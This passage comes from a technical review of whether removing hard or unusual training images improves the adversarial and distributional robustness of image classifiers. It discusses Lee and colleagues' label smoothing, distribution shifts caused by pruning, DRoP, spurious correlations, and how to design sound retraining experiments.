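Removing the low-scoring images also reduced robust overfitting, a common problem in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines. On CIFAR-10, removing about 30% of the images eliminated the decline with PGD training, as did removing 50% with TRADES. Removing images at random did not prevent it. However, stopping training at the peak avoids most of the damage without removing any images, and the robust accuracies in the table already come from the best point in training.

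*Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning* (2022) selected samples by loss, mainly to save time. It reports that this sped up adversarial training and also improved robustness on MNIST.

### Why memorising hard images might lower robustness

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of why removal could help. They score each image by how often the network misclassifies its unmodified version during training, and call images with high scores hard examples.

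Their first argument is that an attack can widen the gap between how strongly hard and easy images pull on the weights during training. In a simple two-class model, an image on the correct side of the boundary at distance d has a pull roughly proportional to σ(−d), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). An attack moves the image closer to the boundary by ε, which changes the pull to σ(−(d − ε)). Take a hard image at distance 0.5 and an easy one at distance 3. Without an attack, their pulls are 0.38 and 0.05. With ε = 1, they are 0.62 and 0.12, so the gap grows from 0.33 to 0.50. Lee and colleagues prove that the gap always grows if ε is less than the average of the two distances. This is consistent with measurements on CIFAR-10, where the network's average error rose steeply with ε on the 10,000 hardest images but hardly changed on the 10,000 easiest.

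The second argument is about memorisation. The usual test for it, leaving a sample i out of training, can be written as

mem(i) = Pr(correct on i, trained with i) − Pr(correct on i, trained without i)

Computing this for every image would require retraining the model once per image, so Lee and colleagues use their difficulty score instead and build a mathematical model of the effects of memorisation.

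In the model, the label y is −1 or +1, and an image is a list of numbers called features. One strong feature clearly indicates the label, d weak features indicate it only slightly, and one memorisation feature stands for whatever lets the network recognise a hard image it has already seen. The table shows the average value of each feature, where η is the strength of the strong feature and β is a number between 0 and 1.

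| Feature | Normal image | Hard image seen in training | New hard image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | ηy | 0 | 0 |
| Weak (d of them) | βηy | βηy | βηy |
| Memorisation | 0 | ηy | βηy |

Features marked 0 are exactly zero, and the others vary around their average with variance 1. An attacker can shift each feature by up to ε, with βη < ε < η. This is enough to reverse a weak feature but not a strong one. The main result (Theorem 7 in the text and Theorem 3 in the appendix) then follows in four steps:

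1. Adversarial training gives the weak features a weight of zero. After an attack their average is βη − ε in the direction of the label, which is negative, so relying on them would make the network wrong more often than right.
2. The strong feature and the memorisation feature both survive attacks on training images, because η − ε is positive. With m normal and n hard images, their weights are m/√(m² + n²) and n/√(m² + n²). More hard images therefore shift weight from the strong feature to the memorisation feature.
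3. A new hard image has no strong feature, so the prediction depends on the memorisation feature and on a constant b that the network adds to every input. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and let g = |b|√(m² + n²)/n. Then the clean accuracy on new hard images is ½[Φ(βη + g) + Φ(βη − g)]. The robust accuracy is the same expression with βη − ε in place of βη.
4. Adding hard images makes g smaller, so the prediction depends less on the constant and more on the memorisation feature. On a clean image this feature points towards the right label, so clean accuracy rises. On an attacked image it points the wrong way, so robust accuracy falls.

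For example, with η = 2, β = 0.25, ε = 1, b = 0.2 and m = 900, increasing n from 100 to 300 raises clean accuracy on new hard images from 54% to 66% and lowers robust accuracy from 46% to 34%.

A companion theorem states that hard images in training also lower both accuracies on *normal* test images. It gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which can be tiny. In the same example, robust accuracy on normal images falls by about 0.05 points.

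Both theorems depend on the constant b, which Lee and colleagues assume isn't zero. The number of hard images affects accuracy only through g, and g is zero if b is zero, so adding hard images would then change nothing. Zero would be the natural value for b because the model treats the two classes symmetrically. The model also gives all hard images the same memorisation feature, whereas a network that memorises an oddly lit cat may learn something useless for an oddly angled chair. The theorems are best read as a precise statement of one way memorisation could help clean accuracy and hurt robustness, a pattern Li, Luo and colleagues took from earlier work.

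### Testing this on real images

The experiments don't rely on these assumptions. In one, Lee and colleagues adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without the 5,000 hardest images. Networks trained with these images reached up to 100% robust accuracy on them, while those trained without them reached 0%. The 0% is less surprising given that Lee and colleagues had selected the images that networks most often get wrong. A network trained without the 5,000 easiest images still did well on them.

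A second, more convincing experiment compared networks trained on only the 10,000 hardest images with networks trained on only the 10,000 easiest. Ordinary training worked about equally well on both sets, giving 77.6% and 78.5% clean accuracy respectively. Adversarial training gave 61.6% clean and 39.6% robust accuracy on the easy images, but only 19.9% and 8.7% on the hard ones. Random guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. The hard images clearly contain information about their classes, but adversarial training can't make much use of it.

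Lee and colleagues then used a method close to the four-step procedure, with difficulty as the score. They removed the 5,000 hardest images, 10% of the training set, before adversarial training began. In another run, they kept these images but gave them random labels. The robust accuracies below were measured under adaptive auto attack, a strong attack similar to AutoAttack.

| The 5,000 hardest images | Clean accuracy, PGD training | Robust accuracy, PGD training | Clean accuracy, TRADES | Robust accuracy, TRADES |
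| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kept | 86.8% | 46.1% | 84.8% | 46.7% |
| Kept with random labels | 82.3% | 45.7% | 82.1% | 46.2% |
| Removed | 86.0% | 48.8% | 84.7% | 48.8% |

Removal raised robust accuracy by more than two points and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point, the best result for removal in any of these studies. Replacing the true labels of the hardest images with random ones lowered clean accuracy by about three to five points but robust accuracy by only about half a point, so the true labels must have contributed very little to robustness.

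These figures are from the end of training, however, when robust overfitting may already have set in. In the paper's main experiments, a network trained with PGD on all the data reached 51.8%, higher than the 48.8% that removal achieved here. In those experiments, Lee and colleagues trained on all the data for 90 passes, then removed the hardest 10% for the last 20. Removal improved robustness by 0.8 points with PGD training and 0.6 with TRADES. Much of the larger gain in the table therefore probably comes from reducing overfitting.

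The best amount to remove also varies. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10 by Lee and colleagues, removing the hardest 20% raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the easiest 20% instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.7% and left clean accuracy unchanged. Robust accuracy declined again when they removed more than 20% of the hard images. At ε = 2/255, removing even 10% lowered it, by 0.3 points with PGD training and 0.6 with TRADES. They used WRN-28-10, a large network. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* found that the gain fades in large networks of this type, so the two papers don't fully agree. Differences in how they scored samples and when they removed them might explain this.

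Another experiment makes it less clear what causes the gain. Some CIFAR-10 classes contain far more of the hardest images than others. Lee and colleagues compared removing the hardest 10% of all images with removing the hardest 10% of each class, using four difficulty scores and training with TRADES. Robust accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points when they ignored class, but changed by only −0.1 to +0.1 points when they removed the same share from each class. Clean accuracy fell in all eight cases. Lee and colleagues conclude that balancing the classes makes it harder to select the harmful images accurately. But the gain could also come from the changed class proportions, in which case it would matter less which images are removed than how many are removed from each class.

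### Keeping the hard images

If hard images help clean accuracy and hurt robustness, a researcher might keep them but change their weight in training. Giving them more weight seems to backfire. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* tested GAIRAT, a method that gives more weight to images near the decision boundary. Compared with ordinary PGD training, GAIRAT raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.1% to 59.5% under PGD attack but lowered it from 48.1% to 32.3% under AutoAttack. MART, which gives more weight to images that the network classifies with low confidence, showed a smaller version of the same pattern compared with TRADES. These results, which come from reweighting images rather than removing them, support the view that hard images can do harm in adversarial training.

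Lee and colleagues reduce the influence of hard images by changing their labels. In ordinary training, the target is a probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing lowers the 1 a little and divides the rest among the other classes, so that the network has less reason to become extremely confident. Their method, difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS), smooths an image's label more the harder the image is. If S is the image's difficulty, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the target for the correct class is

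1 − (1 − λ)S,

where λ is the target for the hardest image. With ten classes and λ = 0.5, the easiest image keeps a target of 1. An image with S = 0.2 gets 0.9 for the correct class and about 0.011 for each of the others, and the hardest image gets 0.5 and about 0.056.

Lee and colleagues derive this rule from an extension of their model, but the derivation is shaky. It minimises a linear function of the images' smoothing factors, each of which can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Such a function reaches its minimum when each factor is either 0.5 or 1, which would mean full smoothing for some images and none for the rest. The support for a gradual rule therefore comes from the experiments.

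The table shows how many points each method gained or lost compared with PGD adversarial training on all the data. "Uniform smoothing" applies the same amount of smoothing to every image, in most cases about the average amount that DPLS applies. Robust accuracy is again measured under adaptive auto attack.

| Data and ε | Clean, hardest 10% removed | Clean, uniform smoothing | Clean, DPLS | Robust, hardest 10% removed | Robust, uniform smoothing | Robust, DPLS |
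| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +0.2 | +2.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | −0.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +2.0 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 | +5.7 | +3.2 | +6.8 |
| STL-10 (larger photographs), 8/255 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.8 | 0.0 | −1.1 | +1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.7 | −0.4 | +2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | −1.2 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.1 | +1.5 |

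DPLS improved robust accuracy more than removal did in all six rows and in the six matching comparisons with TRADES. Removal lowered clean accuracy in all 12 cases, while DPLS raised it in five and never lowered it by more than 0.8 points. Uniform smoothing did little for robustness outside SVHN, so most of the benefit comes from concentrating the smoothing on hard images.

The comparison somewhat favours DPLS, because Lee and colleagues chose λ separately for each dataset and training method but always removed 10%. On CIFAR-10 with PGD training, removing 20% would have narrowed the gap in robust accuracy to 0.7 points but widened the gap in clean accuracy to 2.4. On SVHN, the measured benefit also depends heavily on the attack. DPLS appeared to add 24 points under PGD, but the gain was only 6.8 points (the figure in the table) under the stronger attack.

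DPLS removes no images, so a change in the mix of classes can't explain the improvement. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 67.6% to 68.7% on the five easier classes and from 36.0% to 39.4% on the five harder ones.

Lee and colleagues also tried giving hard images less weight in the loss, in proportion to their difficulty, without changing the labels. With PGD training, this raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 86.1%. DPLS reached 54.0% robust accuracy and 87.1% clean accuracy. Too much smoothing also lowered clean accuracy, however. With λ set to 0.1, which made the target for the correct class on the hardest image no higher than for any other class, clean accuracy fell to 85.2% and robust accuracy was no better than at λ = 0.5.

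## When is the effect really a distribution shift?

The gain that Lee and colleagues got from removing hard images may have come partly from the change in class proportions. The same problem can arise with groups that nobody has labelled, such as pictures from one camera, one hospital or one time of day.

A sample may have unusual activations because it belongs to a rare group, and a researcher who mistakes it for a harmful one deletes useful data. Deleting samples also changes the mix of the training data, which can raise or lower robustness scores even if none of the deleted samples were harmful.

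### An invented example

Suppose a network classifies pictures of vehicles, nearly all of them taken in daytime. Night pictures are dark and produce low activations, so a researcher who removes the pictures with the lowest activations deletes most of the night ones. The first two rows of the table give invented accuracies before and after retraining, and the other rows are derived from them.

| Test images | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after | Robust accuracy, before | Robust accuracy, after |
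| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daylight only | 95% | 95% | 50% | 51% |
| Night only | 80% | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| 1% night | 94.85% | 94.65% | 49.7% | 50.6% |
| 50% night | 87.5% | 77.5% | 35% | 30.5% |

On a test set with 1% night images, robust accuracy after removal is 0.99 × 51 + 0.01 × 10 = 50.6%. The researcher would report a gain of 0.9 points in robust accuracy for a loss of 0.2 points in clean accuracy, which looks like a good trade. On the half-and-half test set, the same removal lowers robust accuracy by 4.5 points and clean accuracy by 10 points.

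Suppose removal lowers robust accuracy by 10 points on night scenes and raises it by 1 point on all other images. If a share q of the test images shows night scenes, overall robust accuracy changes by (1 − q) × 1 − q × 10 = 1 − 11q points, so removal looks helpful whenever q is below 1/11, or about 9%. Test sets often come from the same collection as the training data, so the rare groups that a filter is most likely to delete are usually rare in the test set too, which makes the damage to them the hardest to see.

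Filtering the test set as well would be worse, because dropping the night images from the half-and-half set would raise the original network's robust accuracy from 35% to 50% without retraining.

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of shift, and deleting samples can cause any of them. For example, removing most night pictures from a training set causes low data drift, meaning that a group is much rarer in training than in use. Removing all of them causes an unseen data shift. If most of the night pictures show lorries, removing the few that show cars strengthens a spurious correlation, so the network can learn to treat darkness as a sign of a lorry.

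These shifts can also occur together. In iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras, the test pictures come from new cameras and some species are much rarer than others. Jeon and colleagues evaluated more than 100,000 models and found that combined shifts usually lowered accuracy more than single ones.

### Can activations reveal where a sample comes from?

Activation statistics can often identify a sample that comes from an entirely different dataset. When Liu and colleagues tested neuron activation coverage on networks trained on CIFAR-10, it mistook an average of 18.3% of images from other datasets for CIFAR-10 images, compared with 24.3% for the strongest earlier method. They also found that units in a late part of ResNet-50 behaved differently for photographs and sketches. A correctly labelled sketch could therefore be flagged just because it is a sketch.

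The score multiplies each activation by a gradient, which accounts for part of its ability to detect unfamiliar images. In a test of an ImageNet network on pictures from the nature site iNaturalist, using one late layer, 16.6% of the pictures passed as familiar with the full score and 35.7% with the activations alone, so the activations alone still detected almost two thirds of them. The choice of layers made an even larger difference. On CIFAR-100, 85.8% of the unfamiliar images passed when the score used only the last of four blocks of layers, but about 40% when it used all four.

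Liu and colleagues also measured how much of each unit's range the training data covers. Among versions of a network saved at different points in training, those with higher coverage tended to be more accurate on image styles left out of the training data. Choosing the version by coverage instead of by accuracy on familiar images raised average accuracy on the new styles by 0.2 to 1.1 points, depending on the network design. Coverage may therefore be a better indicator of robustness to shifts than of adversarial robustness. That would be a mild argument against deleting either tail, though an indirect one, because the experiment compared versions of a network rather than training sets.

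Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well whole networks separate their classes. For each connection in the last layer, they multiply the weight by the activation entering it and record how often the product is large for images of each class. They then compute the distance between classes as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these frequencies. These are their results for InceptionV3, a large image classifier:

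| Training | Test images | Mean distance between classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | ImageNet | 0.008 |
| ImageNet with random labels | ImageNet | 0.012 |
| ImageNet with normal labels | ImageNet | 0.365 |
| ImageNet with normal labels | ImageNet-R (cartoons, toys and other stylised versions) | 0.064 |

A network trained on random labels can fit them only by memorising them, and its classes stayed almost as close together as in the untrained network. But the distance between classes was also low when a properly trained network processed correctly labelled pictures in an unfamiliar style. A low distance can therefore mean that the labels were meaningless or that the images were unusual, and the distance alone isn't enough to determine which. The image sets also aren't perfectly comparable, because ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

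The paper defines a product as "large" if its absolute value exceeds n times the sum of all products entering the same unit, where n is the number of inputs. Every product passes if the sum is negative, and almost none do if it is clearly positive. As printed, the formula therefore mostly measures whether a unit's input sum is negative.

Khaitan and Banerjee also tried ordinary distances between the classes' activations, which gave no consistent pattern. In InceptionV3, the average distance was 13.6 before training and 15.7 after normal training, but it was largest, at 29.6, after training on random labels, which taught the network nothing useful.

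Rare groups within a training set can be much harder to find than images from another collection. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five scores could pick out minority samples that contradict a known shortcut, such as a water bird on land, in ten datasets. Two of the scores measure how far a sample's activations in a pretrained network lie from the centre of a cluster or class. On three realistic datasets, these two scores were close to chance. In one set of car pictures, ranking by distance from the class centre gave an average precision of 5.2%, compared with 5.0% for a random ranking.

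This is probably because such a sample combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. A picture of a car beside an object that usually appears with another kind of car still looks ordinary overall, whereas a picture taken at night looks different throughout. So activation filters are probably most dangerous for groups that differ in overall appearance. They may affect the proportions of other groups about as much as random removal would, though even that can leave too few samples. Wu and Ma (2026) argue in *Mapping the Concept Landscape* that choosing data by compressed activations leaves rare concepts poorly covered, and they propose selecting samples by the concepts they contain instead.

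### Changing the mix without removing anything harmful

*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) describes a simple model in which changing the class proportions changes the accuracies even though every sample is sound. Each sample is a single number. Both classes are normally distributed, class A with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5, and class B with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The classifier chooses a cut-off and assigns every number above it to class B.

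With equally large classes, the cut-off with the fewest errors is about −0.17, which misclassifies 4.8% of class A and 12.1% of class B. Deleting a random half of class A gives errors on class B more weight, so the best cut-off moves to −0.33, where both error rates are 9.1%. Accuracy on the worse class improves by three points, although the deleted samples were no worse than those that remain. The average error over two equally large classes rises from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

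How the samples are chosen also matters. A filter that deletes everything close to a class's mean also removes more of class A, because class A's numbers lie closer together. But the cut-off stays where it was, because the data around it hasn't changed.

Real pruning methods can do much more damage. Vysogorets and colleagues tested Dynamic Uncertainty, which scores images by predicted probabilities rather than activations and keeps those for which the probability of the correct class varies most during training. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the method had some of the best average accuracies but very poor accuracy on the worst class. When it kept only 10% of CIFAR-100, it removed some classes completely. It tended to remove more images from classes on which the original network was already less accurate.

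DRoP (short for "distributionally robust pruning") sets a quota for each class and then removes random images within it. A researcher first trains a network on all the data and measures the accuracy rₖ for each class k on held-out images. To keep a share d of the dataset, the researcher keeps this share of class k:

dₖ = d(1 − rₖ)/Z, with Z = Σ(1 − rₖ)Nₖ/N

Nₖ is the size of class k, and N is the size of the dataset. Suppose two classes have 500 images each, with accuracies of 90% and 60%, and the goal is to keep half the data. Then Z = 0.25, and the method keeps 100 images (20%) from the easier class and 400 (80%) from the harder one. If a class's quota exceeds 100%, the method keeps the whole class and divides the surplus among the other classes.

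On CIFAR-100, removing half the data in this way raised VGG-19's accuracy on its worst class from 35.8% to 45.4%, but average accuracy fell by almost six points. Keeping all the data and giving more weight to classes with high error rates raised worst-class accuracy by 5.7 points.

In another experiment, Vysogorets and colleagues kept the class proportions produced by established difficulty scores but chose which images to remove from each class at random. This often gave better worst-class accuracy than removing the images the scores selected. For this kind of robustness, much of the benefit seems to come from how many images remain in each class. The paper doesn't test whether this holds under attack.

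Applying one activation cut-off to all the data also unintentionally determines how many samples of each class remain. If the class with low norms is easy, removing the low tail could improve accuracy on the worst class, but if it is hard, the removal will probably make that class worse. Either result could be mistaken for evidence about whether the removed samples were harmful.

The way researchers average accuracies can also change the result, as in the night example. When Vysogorets and colleagues applied DRoP to Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group rose considerably, but average accuracy fell sharply once 40% or less of the data remained. They explain that their average weights each group by its share of the original training set, so most of the weight falls on the groups from which DRoP removes the most images.

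### When removing hard samples helps under a shift

A changed mix can't explain every benefit of pruning. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found that a few hard samples can be responsible for most of a shortcut. Their score is the network's error on a sample early in training,

‖p(x) − y‖₂,

where p(x) is the list of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. It therefore measures difficulty and not activation level.

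In one experiment, researchers drew a line through 100 training images of one CIFAR-10 class, or 0.2% of the training set. They then drew the same line through test images of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class. The network assigned almost none of them to that class when the 100 training images were the easiest ones, but nearly all of them when the training images were the hardest ones and the line was prominent enough.

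In the easy images, the object is enough to predict the class. The network relied on the line early in training but later stopped using it. In the hard images, the line remained the simplest way to reduce the loss, so the network kept using it.

Mulchandani and Kim then tried removing such samples. They trained a network to classify faces as male or female on data in which 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. The network learned to treat glasses as a sign of a man. Leaving out the hardest 10% of pictures of men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, but leaving out up to 97% of the easiest did not help. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

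A researcher who doesn't know which pictures contain the shortcut can remove the hardest samples of every class. This also worked on the faces, because pictures with glasses were spread evenly over all levels of difficulty, so the hardest samples included the few that needed to be removed.

When the shortcut is strong, the same filter instead makes the network rely on it more. Most water birds in the Waterbirds dataset appear on water, so a network can use the background to classify even an otherwise difficult water bird. The hardest pictures are then mostly birds on the wrong background, and removing them takes away the counterexamples from which a network learns not to rely on the background.

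Dharmasiri and colleagues' results show how much damage this can do. They chose 40% of each dataset in several ways, balancing the classes and ranking images by difficulty with the same kind of early-error score as Mulchandani and Kim. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 58.2% after training on random images, 74.6% on the hardest and 30.2% on the easiest. The order was reversed on CelebA's hair-colour task, where the hardest images gave 38.3% and the easiest 79.0%.

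For strong shortcuts, Mulchandani and Kim therefore need to know which group each sample belongs to. They remove the hardest samples only from the groups that contain the shortcut. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 90.9% and lowered mean accuracy from 98.1% to 92.5%. Some of the gain may come from balancing the classes, because they also pruned until both were the same size. On MultiNLI, a language task in which negation words serve as a shortcut, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 75.9%, and mean accuracy fell by less than two points.

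Restarting the network from new weights matters. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tried to repair networks that had already learned a shortcut from a few examples. Deleting those examples and training for another 70 passes left the shortcut about as strong as before on all three datasets. A researcher who continued training instead of restarting could wrongly conclude that the deleted examples had been harmless.

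### Do robustness to attacks and robustness to shifts improve together?

A filter could make a network more robust to PGD and less robust to a change in lighting. Earlier research had found such a trade-off for adversarial training, which can make a network rely more on shortcuts. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, investigated when this happens, using a simple model with a core feature that always agrees with the label and a spurious one that agrees with it with probability ζ. For each feature, they define how easily it separates the classes as

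m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ,

where μ is the feature's average for one class (the other class has −μ) and Σ is its covariance. They fit a linear classifier, shift all training samples slightly in the direction that hurts it most, fit a second classifier to the shifted data and test both on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

The second classifier did worse on the new data, which is the known trade-off, when the spurious feature was strongly correlated with the label and easier to separate than the core feature. Under an ℓ∞ limit, however, it could do better if the correlation was moderate or if the core feature was easier to separate.

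An ℓ∞ attack can shift every feature by the same amount. If the core feature averages 2 and the spurious one averages 1, a shift of 0.1 removes 5% of the core signal but 10% of the spurious one, so the spurious feature becomes relatively less useful to the classifier. An ℓ2 attack limits the total distance instead and shifts the features the classifier relies on most by a larger amount, so the core feature may not have this advantage.

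Removing samples can change ζ. Suppose 950 of 1,000 training images follow a shortcut and 50 contradict it, so ζ is 95%. If a filter deletes 40 of those 50 and nothing else, ζ rises to 950/960, or 99%. Adversarial training on the filtered data could then be more likely to strengthen the model's reliance on the shortcut, even while robust accuracy on ordinary test images improves.

Wang and colleagues confirmed their predictions on artificial data with two features, including with standard adversarial training. They did not test natural images, because it is hard to measure how separable their features are. The result is a good reason to measure both kinds of robustness, but it can't be used to predict whether either will rise or fall in a large network.

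### Harmful or merely rare?

A sample's position in a ranking usually doesn't show whether the effect is a distribution shift. In *Data Pruning*, Freese and Theunissen (2026) ranked images by the early-error score and by how often a network learned an image and then forgot it. On clean data, it made little difference which end of the ranking they removed first, as long as they removed only a moderate share. After they mislabeled 30% of the training images, most of these moved to the high end. Removing images from the low end now made accuracy collapse, while starting at the high end improved it at first. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, removing the images with the highest early error worked almost as well as knowing exactly which labels were wrong.

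The amount of remaining data also matters. When Freese and Theunissen removed nearly all the data, networks trained on the easiest images did better than those trained on the hardest, and networks trained on random images did best. An image that is redundant in a large dataset can be essential in a small one. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) found that dropping the highest-scoring samples improved accuracy when 60% of the data was removed but not when 50% was, so the difficult samples did no harm when enough other data remained.

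According to Dharmasiri and colleagues, high difficulty scores can also go to a mix of rare but informative images, mislabelled images, and images so different from the rest that they teach the network nothing useful. They tested skipping the highest-scoring 3% and keeping the next hardest images. With only 2% or 5% of Waterbirds left, this gave better worst-group accuracy than keeping the very hardest images. The mix of groups can't explain the improvement, because the new selection followed the shortcut slightly more closely.

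In another test, they kept the same number of images from each group but chose either the hardest ones or random ones. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was similar or lower with the hardest images than with random ones. So the choice of images within a group can matter even when the group proportions stay the same.

Checking the label is the obvious first step, but a correct label doesn't make a sample harmless. It is more useful to ask what happens to *similar* test images when the sample disappears from training, and what would happen if the training set contained more samples like it. These are the effects one would expect:

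| Flagged sample | Label | Effect of removing such samples | Effect of adding more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frog labelled "dog" | Wrong | Frogs become easier to classify | More errors on frogs |
| Night picture of a car | Correct | Night accuracy falls | Night accuracy rises |
| Water bird on land | Correct | Network relies more on the background | Network relies less on it |
| Man with glasses whose face is hard to classify | Correct | Fewer errors on women with glasses | More errors on women with glasses |

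In the invented example, accuracy on night images fell from 80% to 60%, so the network had clearly learned something useful from the deleted pictures. They may also have lowered its robust accuracy in daylight by one point. Whether that makes them harmful depends on how often the network will be used at night, which activation scores don't measure. The comparison also requires test images from the suspected group, which are often scarce for the same reason that the group is rare in training.

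The pictures of men with glasses are the hardest to classify as harmful or rare. Each picture is genuine and correctly labeled, and removing a few of them made the network more robust. But they are harmful only because the training set contains no women with glasses. Adding pictures of women with glasses would probably weaken the same shortcut without deleting anything.

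## What would a sound retraining experiment look like?

A network retrained without the flagged samples may be more robust because those samples were harmful, because the training set is smaller, because the mix of classes has changed, or by chance. In a sound experiment, the researcher trains further networks to test these explanations.

### Which networks to compare

Suppose a researcher scores the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by their activations, flags 2,500 of them, and finds that a network retrained on the other 47,500 is more robust. Retraining on each set below tests an alternative explanation for the gain.

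| Training set | Rival explanation |
| --- | --- |
| All images except 2,500 random ones | Removing any 2,500 images would have helped |
| All except 2,500 random ones from the same classes and sources as the flagged ones | The changed mix caused the gain |
| All except the 2,500 with the highest loss | Activations add nothing to what the loss already shows |
| All except the low tail, and all except the high tail | One tail causes the whole gain and the other does nothing or even harm |
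| All except the most extreme 1%, 2%, 10% or 20% | The gain depends on one lucky cut-off |
| The 47,500 images plus some of the flagged ones | Something other than the flagged images caused the gain |
| The same 47,500 images, with another network design | The effect is a quirk of one design |

Removing 5% of the images also means about 5% fewer weight updates if the number of passes through the data stays the same. The random-removal control gets the same number of updates as the filtered network, so the reduction can't explain a difference between them.

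For the matched control, if 1,500 of the flagged images show cats, the researcher removes 1,500 randomly chosen cat images instead. Images can also be matched by source, such as a camera, a hospital or a website. Matching works only for groups the researcher knows about. Clusters of similar activations could stand in for unlabelled groups, but if the clusters are very small, the control images will be almost the same as the flagged ones, and the comparison could hide a real effect.

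Using removal by loss as a control is hard to interpret when the loss and activation scores select many of the same images. If each list has 2,500 images and 2,000 are on both, the two training sets differ by only 500 images each way, and the networks will probably perform about the same. A sharper test is to remove only images selected by the activation score but not by loss, and compare this with removing the same number selected only by loss, or by neither score.

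The researcher can put back a random half of the flagged images, retrain, and check whether about half the robustness gain disappears. This is more useful than putting them all back, which recreates the original dataset. The researcher can also train two networks on a smaller random subset of the unflagged images, adding the flagged images for one and the same number of other unflagged images for the other. If the flagged images are harmful in themselves, the network trained with them should be less robust.

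A second architecture allows two tests. Training it on the data filtered using the first network shows whether the same images harm both. Scoring the images again with the second network, then filtering and retraining, shows whether the method works for it too, even if it flags different images. Larger networks are especially important to test because removing hard images helped less or did harm in some of them.

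The researcher should choose the layer, tail, cut-off and training checkpoint without using the final test images, for example by setting aside 5,000 training images at the start and comparing the options on those. The final results should include accuracy for each class and known group, since a filter can improve the average while harming a rare group. They should also include accuracy on corrupted images or images from a new source.

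### How large a gain has to be

When robust accuracy is near 50%, the standard error of one network's score on 10,000 test images is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.005, or 0.5 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent networks' scores is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.7 points. A one-point gain is therefore about 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about one comparison in six.

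Testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise. If d is the share of the n images that exactly one network classifies correctly, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(d/n). With d = 12% and n = 10,000, that is 0.35 points, so a one-point difference is nearly three standard errors. But this only shows that these two networks differ, which can happen even when networks are trained on identical data from different random initial weights.

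Measuring that variation requires repeated training runs. If robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.7 points from this source alone. Five runs per training set reduce it to 0.3 points, and 20 reduce it to 0.16.

Trying many settings makes false gains more likely. Suppose a researcher tests 40 combinations of layer, tail and cut-off, none of which has any real effect. If the comparisons are independent and each has a standard error of 0.7 points, the best one will show a gain of about 1.5 points on average.

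Rare groups need much larger test sets than they usually get. If a group has 200 test images and robust accuracy is near 50%, the difference in robust accuracy between two networks has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so an experiment could easily miss serious harm to that group.

### How strong random selection can be

The random control needs several draws too, because one random set can give better results than another by chance. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tested six methods of choosing examples to train language models to follow instructions. The methods used gradients, losses, the model's own ratings or the diversity of the data, and none used activation level. Each method chose 10,000 examples from each of two collections, one of over a million examples and one of more than 440,000. The researchers trained two language models on each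 selection and averaged their scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics, programming, knowledge and following instructions.

They also drew five random sets from each collection. The best and worst random sets differed by 1.0 to 2.4 points, depending on the model and collection. In the 24 comparisons, the selection methods beat the best random set five times, never by a full point, and did worse than the worst random set ten times. A researcher who compared a method with only one random set could easily have reported a gain or loss that was due to which set was drawn.

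The paper also reports that no method was significantly better than random selection, but its significance test would probably miss a real gain of one or two points because it compares scores from tasks with very different averages, some near 35% and others above 80%.

Xia and colleagues say random selection does well because it preserves the diversity of the original data. One of the scores, based on a ratio of losses, mostly picked very short instructions. When the researchers clustered the examples and made each method choose from every cluster, selection by loss improved by 3.2 points for one model and 4.9 for the other. But the experiment kept only 1 to 2% of each collection. Random sets that leave out just 5% of the data share most of their samples, so they should differ less.

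Selecting examples by their activations can beat random selection if the activations are used to measure similarity to a known goal. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) averaged each example's last-layer activations in a language model, then selected the 326,000 of 5.8 million examples that were most similar to a few samples of the target tasks. The resulting model averaged 50.9 points, compared with 44.5 for random selection. A better control, random selection that drew equally from each source, scored 47.5, which removes nearly half of the apparent advantage. The random scores are averages of three runs, but the method's score comes from one.

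### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

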